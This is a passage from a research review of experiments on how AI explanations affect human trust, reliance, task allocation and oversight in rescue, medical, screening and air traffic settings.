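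Participants in Kap's task led a simulated search and rescue operation without entering the disaster area. A robot first searched the area, acting alone when it was confident and otherwise giving advice or asking for it. The leader then made a rescue plan for a second robot to carry out. Advising was part of the robots' role, but they also moved and worked while the leader decided, and the mission had a time limit.

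Kap first studied which explanations suit a team leader. He asked volunteers from the 36 teams of Lowland Rescue, a British search and rescue organisation, but received no replies in three weeks. The 21 people who took part were not rescue experts. They ranked five types of explanation in nine situations, first from the team leader's point of view and then from the robot's. The types were a confidence level, a contrastive explanation, a counterfactual, the goal behind an action and the most important feature behind it.

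From the leader's point of view, explanations that gave the most important feature ranked first on average in every kind of situation. The rankings did not differ significantly from the robot's point of view. Kap therefore had no reason to vary the top-ranked type by situation, and instead alternated it with the runner-up. This was a contrastive explanation when the robot acted alone and a confidence level when it gave or requested advice.

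In the main experiment, 23 people received these selected types and another 23 received all five types at random.

| Outcome | Random types | Selected types |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| Understandability, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.99 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 5.07 | 5.87 |
| Situation awareness, out of 100 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| Survivors saved | 34.4% | 36.2% |

The differences in trust and understandability were significant, and the difference in satisfaction was only just significant (p = 0.046). Situation awareness and the number of survivors saved did not differ significantly. People who received the selected types also felt the robot took more account of them as users.

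Kap attributes these gains to fitting the explanations to the leader's role, but his first study found no effect of role. A more cautious interpretation is that people prefer a robot that uses popular types of explanation to one that picks types at random. Consistency may also have contributed, since Kap suggests that a robot could seem more reliable if it used the same types in the same situations. The experiment cannot show which type of explanation produced the gains. When asked what had influenced their answers, participants mentioned the robot's certainty most often, which suggests that the confidence levels mattered.

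The measure of situation awareness was so lenient that it had little chance of revealing a difference. Someone who placed the robot at (15, 15) when it was at (30, 30) still received 6 points out of 10, and everyone scored above 60 out of 100. The number of survivors saved was a better test, but people with more gaming experience saved more survivors, so it also depended on skill at games.

The one behaviour that changed was how often people followed the robot's advice. Those who received the selected types followed it an average of 4.7 times, compared with 6.2 times for the other group, even though they trusted the robot more. The medians Kap reports show the opposite, but his statistical test agrees with the averages, so he may have switched the medians by mistake. He suggests that people who understood the advice better felt able to make their own decisions. A leader who often sees the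 robot's confidence level also knows when it is low. We don't know whether people were right to override the robot, because Kap counted how often they followed its advice but not how often the advice was good.

Some participants complained that the explanations were too long or that there were too many. Two found it hard to keep track of both the map and the chat, and another accepted the outcome of a choice without reading the explanation. To make the comparison between groups fairer, Kap gave every explanation type the same amount of information, but this removed a difference that matters under time pressure. A confidence level can be as short as "80% sure", while a contrastive explanation has to describe an alternative and what is wrong with it.

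## Experiments in which the AI allocates the work or holds authority

People can decide what to do with advice, but they have to either carry out an assigned task or object to it. Suppose the rescue robot now divides the work, taking site A itself and sending the commander to site B. She still needs to know whether the plan is good, but the robot's explanation may also affect whether she accepts the job, how much effort she puts into it and whether she feels responsible for the result.

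A robot assigning work in a rescue team could tell a team member that she is going to site B because she is good at first aid, or because she was slow at clearing rubble on the last mission. Both reasons may be true and support the same division of work, but the second could make her less willing to do the job well. An allocation is also harder to mark as right or wrong than a recommendation, because a plan can save the team ten minutes and still give one person all the dangerous work.

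The AIs in these experiments had different amounts of authority. Some could only ask a person to take over a task, while others chose who would make a decision or made every decision themselves. In most cases the person could refuse or take a task back, so the experiments are better evidence of when people object than of how well they carry out an allocation they dislike.

### Requests to swap tasks

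Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave*, put one person in a team with two software agents with different skills. In one game, the team searched a damaged ship and repaired the damage it found. In the other, it looked for victims in collapsed buildings. Any member could ask another to take over a task, and the other could decline.

The agents followed a fixed rule. On the ship, an agent with nothing else to do accepted a request. Otherwise it declined if the team member asking was better at the task, if the task was too far away or if it had a much longer task list than that team member. A refusal without an explanation is hard to learn from because it could mean that the agent is busy, too far away or worse at the task.

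Each participant played both games, one with agents that gave reasons for their requests and replies and one with agents that didn't. After each game, participants read about new situations, predicted whether an agent would make, accept or decline a request, and explained why. The 36 people in the analysis averaged 0.74 out of 1 after working with the explaining agents and 0.59 after working with the others (p = 0.030). After the game with explanations, they also gave more valid reasons for swapping tasks (an average of 7.67, compared with 4.67) and mentioned workload about twice as often.

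The gain in prediction may be smaller than these scores suggest. Each answer could earn one point for the right prediction and up to three for correct reasons, and the explaining agents had been giving people such reasons throughout the game. The explanations also made no significant difference to how well people knew which team member was best at which task. People were about equally certain of their predictions in both conditions, so those who had received no explanations did not seem to notice that they lacked information.

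Schadd and colleagues conclude that the better mental models did not lead to higher team performance. Their evidence is a questionnaire, in which explanations did not significantly change how fluent the collaboration felt. They report no completion times for the teams with a human member, so it is unclear whether explanations made the teamwork faster. They also don't say whether people accepted more requests when the agents gave reasons.

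### From a better mental model to a faster team

In a pilot study, Schadd and colleagues ran the ship search with teams of five agents and no human member. The agents had perfect knowledge of each other's skills. Teams that swapped tasks on the basis of skill finished an easy version of the search in 54% of the time taken by teams with a fixed division of work, and a difficult version in 57% of the time.

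To achieve some of this gain, a human has to learn what good swaps depend on. The agents in the pilot saved time by using information about who was skilled at what, but explanations did not improve people's knowledge of this in the main experiment. People did learn to think more about workload. In the pilot, however, agents that considered workload and distance as well as skill were 9% slower than those that used skill alone in the easy version and 15% slower in the difficult one. Schadd and colleagues suggest that they had set the limits for workload and distance badly, in which case people may have learned most about the part of the rule that helped the team least.

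Better swaps also have to save more time than the explanations take to read, and the person needs a reason to use what she has learned. On the ship, participants could complete all their own tasks, even if slowly, whereas in the collapsed buildings they needed the agents to clear rubble and the agents needed them to treat victims. Schadd and colleagues think this dependence encouraged people to learn about their teammates. They say explanations helped more in the buildings, but the difference in benefit between the two games was not statistically significant.

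The benefit might take more than one session to appear. Schadd and colleagues recommend this way of swapping tasks especially for teams that care more about learning than about the current task. To test its long-term value, a researcher would have to keep the same team together over many missions and measure whether the time saved eventually exceeded the time spent reading.

### Dividing moral decisions between a nurse and an agent

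In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) gave agents authority over decisions about patients' lives. Experienced ambulance nurses played the doctor in a simulated pandemic and had to send each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited for a decision.

The nurses first worked alone and then with an agent in three arrangements. In one, the agent only gave advice. In another, it divided the work, keeping the routine decisions and giving the nurses those that involved a moral choice, though they could change the division. In the third, the agent made every decision while the nurses supervised, and they could use what they had seen to correct its values for a later round.

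The agent that divided the work scored each patient, starting with 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. Before the task, the nurses had said whether they wanted to prioritize patients by age, profession, gender or family situation, and the agent added or subtracted 0.25 points for each preference. Patients with at least 2.5 points qualified for intensive care, and those with at least 1.5 for the ward.

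If a nurse had chosen to prioritize medical staff and parents, a doctor with children and average symptoms would score 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 and qualify for intensive care. If another patient had the same score and only one bed was left, the agent would leave the decision about both patients to the nurse. An explanation that mentioned only symptoms would not show her that her own answers had raised the doctor's score to the threshold.

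Van der Waa and colleagues consider contrastive (why-not) explanations ideal for explaining why an agent assigned a decision to the nurse or to itself, because there is only one alternative to address. For the agent's own medical decisions, where the contrast is less clear, they prefer explanations that show which features of the patient influenced the decision.

The nurses made little use of the explanations during the task but told the researchers afterwards that they were useful. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that the nurses were short of time or trusted the agent too much. Designers need to know which, because a shorter explanation would help nurses who have no time to read it but not those who see no need to. The researchers also point out that people may feel in control because they can change an allocation, yet lack the time to do so accurately.

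The nurses felt in control of the team's moral conduct when they saw the consequences quickly. When the consequences appeared much later, they felt less in control and less responsible. The study was exploratory, relied largely on interviews and on nurses thinking aloud, and had the nurses try the arrangements in a fixed order. Its findings are good reasons to study delayed consequences further, but they cannot establish which arrangement works best.

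### Showing the possible consequences

People may feel less responsible when they cannot see the consequences of a decision, so describing those consequences beforehand might help. Verhagen tested this in a simulated office fire, designed around the work of the Rotterdam fire brigade and its robot. An agent searched the building for victims while a participant supervised it. Sometimes the team faced a moral decision, such as whether to put out a fire before evacuating someone or whether to send in firefighters to reach a critically injured person.

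The agent predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6. It kept the less sensitive decisions for itself and gave the others to the participant, who could overrule the allocation in either direction. Verhagen derived the predictions from 54 people's ratings of similar situations. For sending in firefighters to rescue someone, the formula was:

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building may collapse − 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety limit − 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire

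Each of the 72 participants worked with two agents in turn. The less autonomous agent gave them every decision with a sensitivity above 3.5, while the more autonomous agent gave them only those above 5.0. People who rated the situations became uncomfortable with an AI deciding once the sensitivity reached about 4.2 on average. With 40 minutes left, a temperature above the limit and a victim far from the source, for example, the sensitivity is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47, so the less autonomous agent would have left the decision to the participant and the more autonomous agent would have kept it.

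Participants also received one of three kinds of message. The basic version described the situation and the options, and stated who would decide and how sensitive the decision was. The second added a "why" explanation, a chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted sensitivity. Instead of the chart, the third added the possible good and bad consequences of the firefighters going in or staying out. This is a what-if explanation in which the agent chooses the conditions.

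Of the last two versions, the chart shows why the agent considers the decision sensitive. The list of consequences gives the participant information she would need to make the decision herself, but does not explain how the agent works.

People who saw the consequences overruled the agent's allocations more often than either of the other groups, by taking more decisions themselves. With the more autonomous agent, they intervened increasingly often once the sensitivity rose above 4.1, close to the point at which the raters had become uncomfortable. The other groups showed no such increase. Seeing the consequences therefore seems to have prompted people to intervene where there was more reason to.

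The type of message had a small effect on what people did with the allocations (an association of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1). The test counted every decision separately, although each person made many. A fairer comparison, using each person's overall rate of agreement with the agent, still showed a significant difference. But across all three groups, people took back only 27% of the decisions rated 4.2 or higher that the more autonomous agent had kept.

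The explanations had no significant effect on trust in the agent's competence or morality, on the share of victims the team rescued, or on how much people said they agreed with the allocations. A study that used only questionnaires would therefore have missed the one effect the explanations did have.

### Does taking a decision back mean taking responsibility?

Verhagen concludes that people take on greater moral responsibility when an agent explains potential consequences. His evidence is that they took back more decisions, and the reasons 22 of the participants gave in interviews. One who had seen the consequences said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions." But participants who had seen the chart gave such reasons almost as often. Control and responsibility came up four times among them and five times among those who had seen consequences.

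Verhagen also used a questionnaire to ask everyone how morally responsible they held themselves and the agent. He included the answers in a combined score but reports no separate comparison of them between the explanation groups. The consequences may have led to more interventions by making people feel more responsible, by alarming them, or by giving them the information they needed to take over a decision more easily.

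The combined score was meant to measure meaningful human control. Verhagen converted five measures to a common scale from 0 to 1 and took the lowest:

control = the lowest of (felt control, situation awareness, understanding of the agent, appropriate interventions, sense of moral responsibility)

The explanations did not significantly affect this score, but a benefit could easily have gone undetected because the score equals a person's lowest component score. Suppose someone scores 0.4 for understanding the agent, 0.6 for moral responsibility, and higher on everything else. If an explanation raises her sense of responsibility to 0.9, her control score stays at 0.4. Understanding of the agent was the most frequent lowest component, at 39% of cases. The lack of a significant effect is therefore only weak evidence that the explanations did not improve control.

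There is also the question of what counts as a good intervention. By the standard of appropriate reliance, a commander makes an error when she overrides a robot that would have been right. Two of the experts in a focus group that Verhagen held earlier took a different view. They thought that unnecessary interventions matter little for meaningful human control, whereas failing to intervene when the robot is wrong matters a great deal. Their preferred measure is the hit rate:

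hit rate = necessary interventions made / all situations in which intervention was necessary

Suppose the robot keeps ten decisions that the commander should make. She takes back six of them, along with six others that the robot could have handled. Her hit rate is 0.6, and the unnecessary interventions do not lower it. She could even score a perfect 1 by taking back every decision, but then the robot would save her no work. Verhagen found some sign of this drawback. Felt control, which included time pressure and keeping an overview, was the weak point in 24% of cases for people who saw the consequences, compared with about 16% or 17% for the other groups.

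The focus group saw a missed intervention by an overloaded operator as a sign that working with the system is too demanding. Verhagen suggests that the robot should communicate less in that case, and that an operator who misses a moral problem through inexperience needs more training. A longer explanation could make the overload worse, even if it helped an inexperienced operator.

Another limitation is that Verhagen wrote the consequences by hand, using his knowledge of the game. A robot in a real fire would have to predict them, and a wrong prediction could lead a commander to take over a decision for a bad reason or leave it with the robot when she shouldn't.

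### How much authority people want an AI to have

The agent's level of autonomy affected more outcomes than its explanations did. The less autonomous agent gave participants 71% of the decisions, compared with 19% for the more autonomous one. Participants trusted the less autonomous agent's morality more (an average of 5.8 out of 7, compared with 5.4) and agreed with more of its allocations. The control score was also higher with this agent, at 51% compared with 47%. Trust in the agents' competence did not differ significantly.

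Verhagen infers that people would rather be more involved than have a more autonomous agent. The ratings support this, but the evidence from stated preferences is weaker. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the two agents. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference. Verhagen also cites earlier research in which people preferred letting an agent allocate the work to allocating it themselves or sharing the allocation, though he suggests that moral decisions may be an exception.

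Surprisingly, nearly half of the participants failed to notice this large difference in authority. They learned from each message who would make one decision, but had to work out for themselves what share of the decisions the agent was keeping overall. A simple "what" message, such as "I have made eight of the last ten decisions", might have made this obvious. Verhagen proposes adding explanations of the agent's general behaviour to those of individual decisions, which would serve a similar purpose.

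### Rank and blame

An AI can also appear to have authority without having any extra powers. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, asked 31 people to guide aircraft past a danger zone in a simple air traffic game. An agent recommended routes, which participants could accept, reject or ignore. Participants held a rank of two stars, while the agent's picture showed a human-like or machine-like figure with one, two or three stars. The agent's recommendations had the same error rates at every rank.

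People were more likely to accept recommendations from subordinate (one-star) agents than from superior (three-star) agents, with odds 1.56 times as high. If they accepted 20% of recommendations from a three-star agent, for example, they would accept about 28% from a one-star agent. People also blamed the human-like agent more when it had three stars than when it had one, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. For machine-like agents, rank made no significant difference to blame.

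Gall and Stanton urge caution about these results because participants hardly seem to have noticed the ranks. Their average ratings of the agents on a scale from follower to leader were almost the same for one, two and three stars. Gall and Stanton also treat accepting recommendations as a measure of trust, but this report counts it as reliance. With so few participants, the experiment is better evidence that a badge can affect reactions to an AI than of how people respond to an AI that is really in charge.

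Gall and Stanton describe two earlier experiments that give some support to the finding about blame. People took more responsibility for failures when they worked with a robot subordinate or peer, and blamed the robot more when it was their supervisor. This would be a problem for an AI allocator that relies on a human to correct it, because a commander who sees the robot as her superior may feel that a bad decision is the robot's fault and so feel less need to prevent it.

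An explanation could strengthen or weaken that tendency. A confident account of why the robot kept a decision might make it seem more accountable for the result, while a description of the possible consequences might remind the commander that she can still step in. Gall and Stanton did not test explanations, and Verhagen did not vary rank. A test would need to vary both explanations and rank, and ask people how responsible they feel before telling them how the mission ended, since people who know it failed have a motive to blame the robot.

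### One AI and several people

In all of these experiments, a single human worked with one or more agents. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025), which concerns an agent that allocates tasks to two people, notes that research has focused mainly on teams of one agent and one human. Findings about how one person responds to an AI allocator may not apply to groups, where the agent's decisions affect relations between people as well as each person's work.

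Suppose the rescue robot leads two crew members, Ana and Ben. Ana can clear a blocked doorway in five minutes and Ben needs eight. The fastest plan gives every doorway to Ana. If she asks why, the robot can truthfully answer that she is quicker, but she may still find it unfair that Ben never does the heavy work. A why-not explanation would have to tell her that Ben is slower. That information is useful for planning, but Ben may not want the robot to share it.

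A what-if explanation could be more helpful here. The robot might say that the rescue would take three minutes longer if Ben cleared the next doorway. The crew could then decide whether a fairer division of work is worth the delay. It probably isn't if someone is trapped behind the door, but it may be during a routine search. For the same reason, researchers testing explanations from an AI leader would have to measure the team's speed, ask each member whether the allocation was fair, and check whether the person with the worst job was still willing to do it on the next mission.

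Researchers would also have to decide who sees each explanation. If the robot explains Ana's task only to her, she and Ben may form different ideas of how it divides the work, but explaining everything to everyone gives each person more to read, much of it about someone else's job. Focus groups on the Austrian employment algorithm suggest that people who read the same explanation can correct each other, but that some may give up and leave the reading to others. If only Ana understood the robot's plan, the crew would depend on her to notice when the plan is wrong.

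## Experiments with professionals and real decisions

Apart from the ambulance nurses in the simulated pandemic, most participants in these experiments were students, crowd workers and other volunteers doing a task they had just learned. Professionals know things that an explanation leaves out. For example, a fire officer who reads that the camera shows heat in a room may immediately ask where the boiler is. This knowledge should make professionals harder to mislead, but they may also have so many cases to get through that they welcome a ready-made reason.

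Professionals' wrong decisions also have real consequences, which the experiments reproduced only in part. Participants worked with real proposals, pictures of skin lesions and realistic air traffic, but no patient went untreated and no aircraft was in danger, so they may have checked the AI less carefully than they would at work.

### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for projects that tackle social problems, with up to $1 million in funding. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 48 real submissions to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The 228 participants did the first round of screening, deciding whether each submission met a minimum standard. Some criteria were objective questions of fact, and others were subjective and called for an opinion.

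*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants made a total of 3,002 decisions about submissions. Each participant was randomly assigned to two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or the recommendation with a written rationale.

In Miller's terms, the rationale is a justification. It looks like a "why" explanation, but Lane and colleagues warn against reading it as an account of how GPT-4 reached its answer.

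Participants who had GPT-4's help, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission than those without help. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or a fail on objective grounds. On subjective criteria, people followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale.

This shows that the rationale was persuasive, but not that it did harm. The 2025 paper treats this kind of screening as a task without a correct answer. A newer version of the study compares the decisions with an independent expert benchmark, according to the abstract published by TECHNIS, which is hosting a talk on it in November 2026. Four human experts provided the benchmark, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology consultancy Okoone. Failing a submission that the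 experts would have advanced counts as a false negative, and advancing one they would have failed as a false positive.

Recommendations alone brought people's decisions closer to the experts', but adding the rationale removed that improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the paper as finding that narratives did not improve decisions "despite inducing higher compliance". People became especially likely to follow recommendations to fail a submission, which reduced false positives but substantially increased false negatives. Neither Okoone nor Wright gives the error rates.

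A hypothetical example shows why the two kinds of error need separate counts. A screener who reviews all 48 submissions with recommendations alone wrongly fails 4 and wrongly advances 8. With rationales, she wrongly fails 10 and wrongly advances 5. Her accuracy drops only from 75% to 69%, but she rejects more than twice as many good proposals. Those errors matter more because a good proposal that fails here may never be reviewed again, while a weak one that advances still has to pass another round.

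Okoone reports that people made the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time when they saw no recommendation, and about 75% of the time when they saw one, with or without a rationale. Most of the rise therefore came from the recommendation itself. The rationale seems to have mainly changed which recommendations people followed, with more of them accepting a "fail" recommendation.

### Why a rationale might stop people checking

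The paper's explanation, as Wright quotes it, is that narratives suppress useful overrides "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Records of people's mouse clicks are partly consistent with this. When GPT-4 recommended a fail on objective grounds, people who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they had a rationale to examine. But the experiment didn't assign people to click more, and those who already disagreed may have clicked more to find grounds for an override, as Lane and colleagues also suggest.

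Other experiments with written narratives had similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a large behavioural experiment, varied how persuasive the narratives were and found no meaningful difference in accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone. Its exploratory analyses suggest that more persuasive narratives may slow people down and make them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. In tests from *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), language models acting as judges became more confident when given an explanation, whatever it said. That people respond the same way is only a hypothesis.

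Lane and Boussioux attribute the extra reliance to the mental load of screening many ideas quickly. If they are right, the effect should shrink in later rounds, where evaluators have fewer proposals and more reason to check. The researchers have suggested testing this.

The benchmark is the study's main weakness. The four experts may share tastes that other good judges don't have, and agreeing with them doesn't necessarily mean picking projects that go on to succeed. The study was also smaller than planned. It had 228 participants, while its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials in advance, listed a planned sample of around 400. The smaller sample reduced the chance of detecting differences between subgroups, such as experts and non-experts.

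### Diagnosing skin lesions

Diagnoses of skin lesions can be right or wrong, so they provide a firmer standard than a panel's preferences. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin lesions from images. They received different kinds of help, including the AI's diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with an explanation written by a language model, and pictures of similar skin conditions (example-based explanations).

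For lay people, the written explanation strengthened the effect of the AI's diagnosis, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong. The explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the diagnosis alone or the similar pictures did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanation and by 14.6% with the diagnosis alone. People given explanations also often became more confident, regardless of whether the AI was right. The written explanations often contained plausible conclusions based on features that were ambiguous or hard to see, and people without medical training could not easily dispute those conclusions.

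As with the commander's robot, the overall effect depends on how often the AI is right. DHInsights doesn't specify whether its figures are percentage points or relative changes, and it gives no figure for a correct diagnosis shown alone. If they are percentage points and a correct diagnosis alone raised accuracy by 10, the explanation would raise accuracy by another 3.4 points when the AI was right and lower it by another 6.5 when the AI was wrong. Lay people would then benefit from the explanation only if the AI was right more than about 66% of the time.

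The physicians were harder to persuade when an explanation did not match their own clinical judgement. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with the written explanation and by 25.8% with the diagnosis alone. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether adding the explanation made physicians less accurate, but a real loss of that size would matter in a clinic.

The explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were correct. This could be useful even without a gain in accuracy, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a specialist. To find out whether that happens, researchers would have to let physicians refer cases and check how often they referred the ones that needed a specialist.

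DHInsights separates cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, but only for lay people. A physician could dismiss a poor explanation and still follow the wrong diagnosis that came with it, so physicians' resistance to explanations is not a measure of their resistance to the AI's advice.

### Heat maps for air traffic controllers

The explanations in these two studies were text a language model wrote about a decision. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested a picture based on the alternatives a program had actually considered. To keep aircraft apart, the program generates many sets of possible routes and scores them on how long any conflict lasts, how long the routes are and how many turns they require. It then repeatedly recombines and alters the sets, mostly those with the best scores.

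The basic display showed only the proposed solution and the instructions the controller would have to give. The heat map also showed the other routes the program had tried, colored green where the aircraft would stay more than 7 nautical miles apart and red where they would come closer. A controller could use it to see why an aircraft should not turn left instead of right (a why-not explanation) or what would happen if it stayed on its new course for longer (a what-if explanation).

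Cartocci and colleagues tested the displays in a simulator in Toulouse with 11 experts and 10 students in the final stage of training. The experts, mostly instructors, averaged 15 years of operational experience. Everyone used both displays. The researchers estimated mental workload from electrical brain activity recorded with an electroencephalography (EEG) headset.

The heat map reduced measured workload (p = 0.034) and made people more willing to use the tool (p = 0.048), but it did not change how much they expected the tool to improve their work. The workload effect was small compared with the differences between individuals, as the choice of display accounted for less than 2% of the variation in workload. Workload may have fallen because the heat map made solutions easier to check, or because people checked them less, which would not be a benefit.

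Cartocci and colleagues found no significant evidence that the heat map's effects depended on expertise, but the interviews suggest that they might. Students generally preferred the heat map. The experts ended up favouring the basic display, which gave a single clear answer and resembled the tools they already used. They warned that the heat map could hide critical information. With groups of only 11 and 10 people, the study could easily have missed such a difference, so the claim that the benefits apply "regardless of participants' level of expertise" is too strong.

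The experts also disagreed with how the program chose between safe routes. They try to share delays and detours fairly between flights, and the program's scoring did not fully capture this. No heat map could resolve that disagreement, and showing the experts more of the routes the program had rejected would not help.

Participants thought the heat map would be more valuable for training and planning than for live control, where time is short. Cartocci and colleagues also cite earlier work that found explanations most useful to controllers when the AI's proposal conflicts with their own judgement or when they have to document a decision. If they already agree with the proposal, an explanation may only add to their workload. This pattern is close to what Miller's account predicts about people who expected a different outcome.

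The study did not measure whether controllers accepted good solutions and rejected bad ones. Its results therefore give some evidence about whether professionals would want such a tool, but not about whether the explanations would make air traffic safer.

### A firefighting robot that proposes where to go

Operators usually steer firefighting robots by remote control, which is difficult when smoke obscures the camera. Verhagen developed a system called TEAMS after talking with firefighters, who wanted a robot that could navigate by itself but also wanted to stay in control. They preferred a system that offered options with visual explanations.

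With TEAMS, the operator marks doors, victims and obstacles on a map. The robot scores places within its range using 22 rules based on what the firefighters said. For example, a place scores very high if the robot can reach it quickly and it is close to a door and a victim. The robot proposes the three best destinations, the operator picks one, and the robot drives there. A chart compares the three best destinations with the three worst on each factor. This is a contrastive explanation, but the program chooses which destinations to compare. An operator who wonders why the robot did not propose the room at the end of the corridor gets an answer only if that room is among the worst three.

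Verhagen compared TEAMS with steering by joystick. Only one firefighting expert took part in this evaluation, and he judged the two systems from videos. Four people without firefighting experience used both systems to drive a small robot through rooms made of moving boxes, with a blurred camera image. Another 26 non-experts watched the videos.

| Measure | Joystick | TEAMS |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes (median, 4 users) | 3 | 0.5 |
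| Rooms explored (median, 4 users) | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Victims found (median, 4 users) | 75% | 33% |
| Operator's workload, out of 100 (26 viewers) | 38.6 | 49.6 |
| Usability, out of 100 (26 viewers) | 64.6 | 47.0 |

The four users covered less ground with TEAMS but still appreciated it, mainly because they found the joystick frustrating. The viewers thought the joystick looked easier. Verhagen concludes that videos are a poor substitute for trying out a robot. This is plausible, because a viewer never feels how hard the robot is to steer. The users had also watched a ten-minute introduction to TEAMS that the viewers were not shown.

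The expert, who had operated firefighting robots, sided with the users. He considered TEAMS an improvement over steering by camera through smoke, but he wanted to be able to take over manually because three suggestions would not always be enough. Like the air traffic controllers, he also questioned the system's priorities. He said a crew sometimes needs a map of the whole building first and might leave victims for the moment, so he wanted the rules to depend on the mission.

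TEAMS differed from the joystick in its autonomy as well as its explanations, so this evaluation cannot show what the explanations contributed. Two of the four users said they had hardly used the chart. Firefighters had asked for visual explanations during the design, so this may be another case of people wanting information that they then ignore, though the evidence comes from only two novices.

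### Does expertise protect against persuasive explanations?

The skin-lesion study provides the best evidence that expertise makes a difference. Written explanations misled lay people, but misled physicians less or not at all. The air traffic interviews offer weaker support. Some controllers, especially students, began to doubt their own solutions when the AI proposed a different one.

The MIT Solve experiment is the main evidence against a general protective effect of expertise. Lane and colleagues report that the AI's effects were consistent across 72 experts and 156 other screeners, and that recommendations with a rationale had more influence on both groups. Morrison and colleagues' bird study also counts against this effect, since its experts were more easily misled when correct examples accompanied wrong advice.

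Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers defined an expert. In the MIT Solve experiment, experts were the organisation's employees, financial sponsors or reviewers. They presumably knew how it selects projects, but not necessarily whether a new health device would work. The Harvard Business School AI Institute calls the other 156 screeners non-experts, while Wright describes all 228 participants as experienced. If both groups were used to judging proposals and neither knew much about the medicine, their similar reactions would not be surprising.

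The tasks also differ in how easily people can check an explanation. A physician told that a lesion has an irregular border can look at the border again, but someone told that a proposal lacks originality may have nothing definite to look at, even after years in the field. In the MIT Solve experiment, the rationale made people more compliant only on subjective criteria. Expertise may therefore help mainly where it lets people check the AI's claims, which would fit Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that overreliance fell when explanations were easier to understand. Neither study was designed to test this.

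People can also resist a persuasive text more easily than a wrong answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which even dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

A professional who resists the AI may be wrong to do so. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decide bail with the help of an algorithm. When the judges overrode its recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The study didn't test explanations, but it shows that experience and independence are not enough to ensure appropriate reliance.

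Lane and colleagues suggest that a different kind of expertise, in working with AI, protects people. Their evidence is the link between clicking and overriding, so this is still mostly conjecture. An experiment could test it by recruiting people with and without knowledge of the field, training half of each group to look for an AI's typical mistakes, and including some wrong recommendations with convincing reasons.

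### Real cases and real use

The MIT Solve experiment is the closest of these to actual work. It used the organisation's own submissions, some of its staff and its usual kind of screening decision. The skin-lesion study used medical images but took place outside a consultation, so participants could not examine the patient or ask how long the lesion had been there. The air traffic and firefighting studies were simulations. None of the experiments had people use an explanation for months as part of their job.

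A few accounts describe AI in real use, but they contain little about explanations. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool that the organisation deployed to help its staff screen applications. The tool estimated each application's probability of advancing to the next round and sorted applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". This probability works like a confidence level, and the sorting directs people's attention to particular cases. The experiment with GPT-4 tested a pass-or-fail recommendation with an argument attached, so its results may not apply to this tool.

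Verhagen cites a field test of a semi-autonomous disaster robot that operators could direct with short spoken commands. The operators used this mode only briefly before taking full manual control. The researchers thought the robot gave operators too little information about its behaviour for them to trust it. This is a reason to try explanations in the field, but the test had no second robot that explained its behaviour, so it could not show that explanations would have helped.

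Evidence from real use is also harder to interpret because some outcomes remain hidden. A court can see how released defendants behave, but not how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues had to develop new statistical methods to address this problem. It also affects project screening, where nobody learns what a rejected project would have achieved. If an organisation gave its staff an AI's written reasons for rejecting proposals, it might see fewer weak projects get through and conclude that the explanations were working, without noticing that it was also losing good projects. To check for this, it could send a random sample of rejected proposals to reviewers who had not seen the AI's recommendations or reasons, and count how many they would have advanced.

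## Meta-analyses and systematic reviews

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. Experiments score performance in different ways, so the researcher first converts each result to a common scale. A usual choice is Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Leaving out a correction for small samples, the formula is:

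g = (team's average − comparison average) / standard deviation

Suppose commanders working with the rescue robot pick the right site 74% of the time, the robot alone 75% and commanders alone 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Then g is −0.2 against the robot and +0.8 against commanders alone. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The researcher averages the values of g, giving the more precise ones more weight. To test whether explanations change the result, she fits a second formula to all the values:

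g = a + b × explanation

Here "explanation" is 1 if participants saw one and 0 if they didn't, so b is the estimated difference. But nobody assigned explanations to experiments at random. If researchers tend to add them to harder tasks, b will include the effect of task difficulty.

### Explanations and confidence levels in 106 experiments

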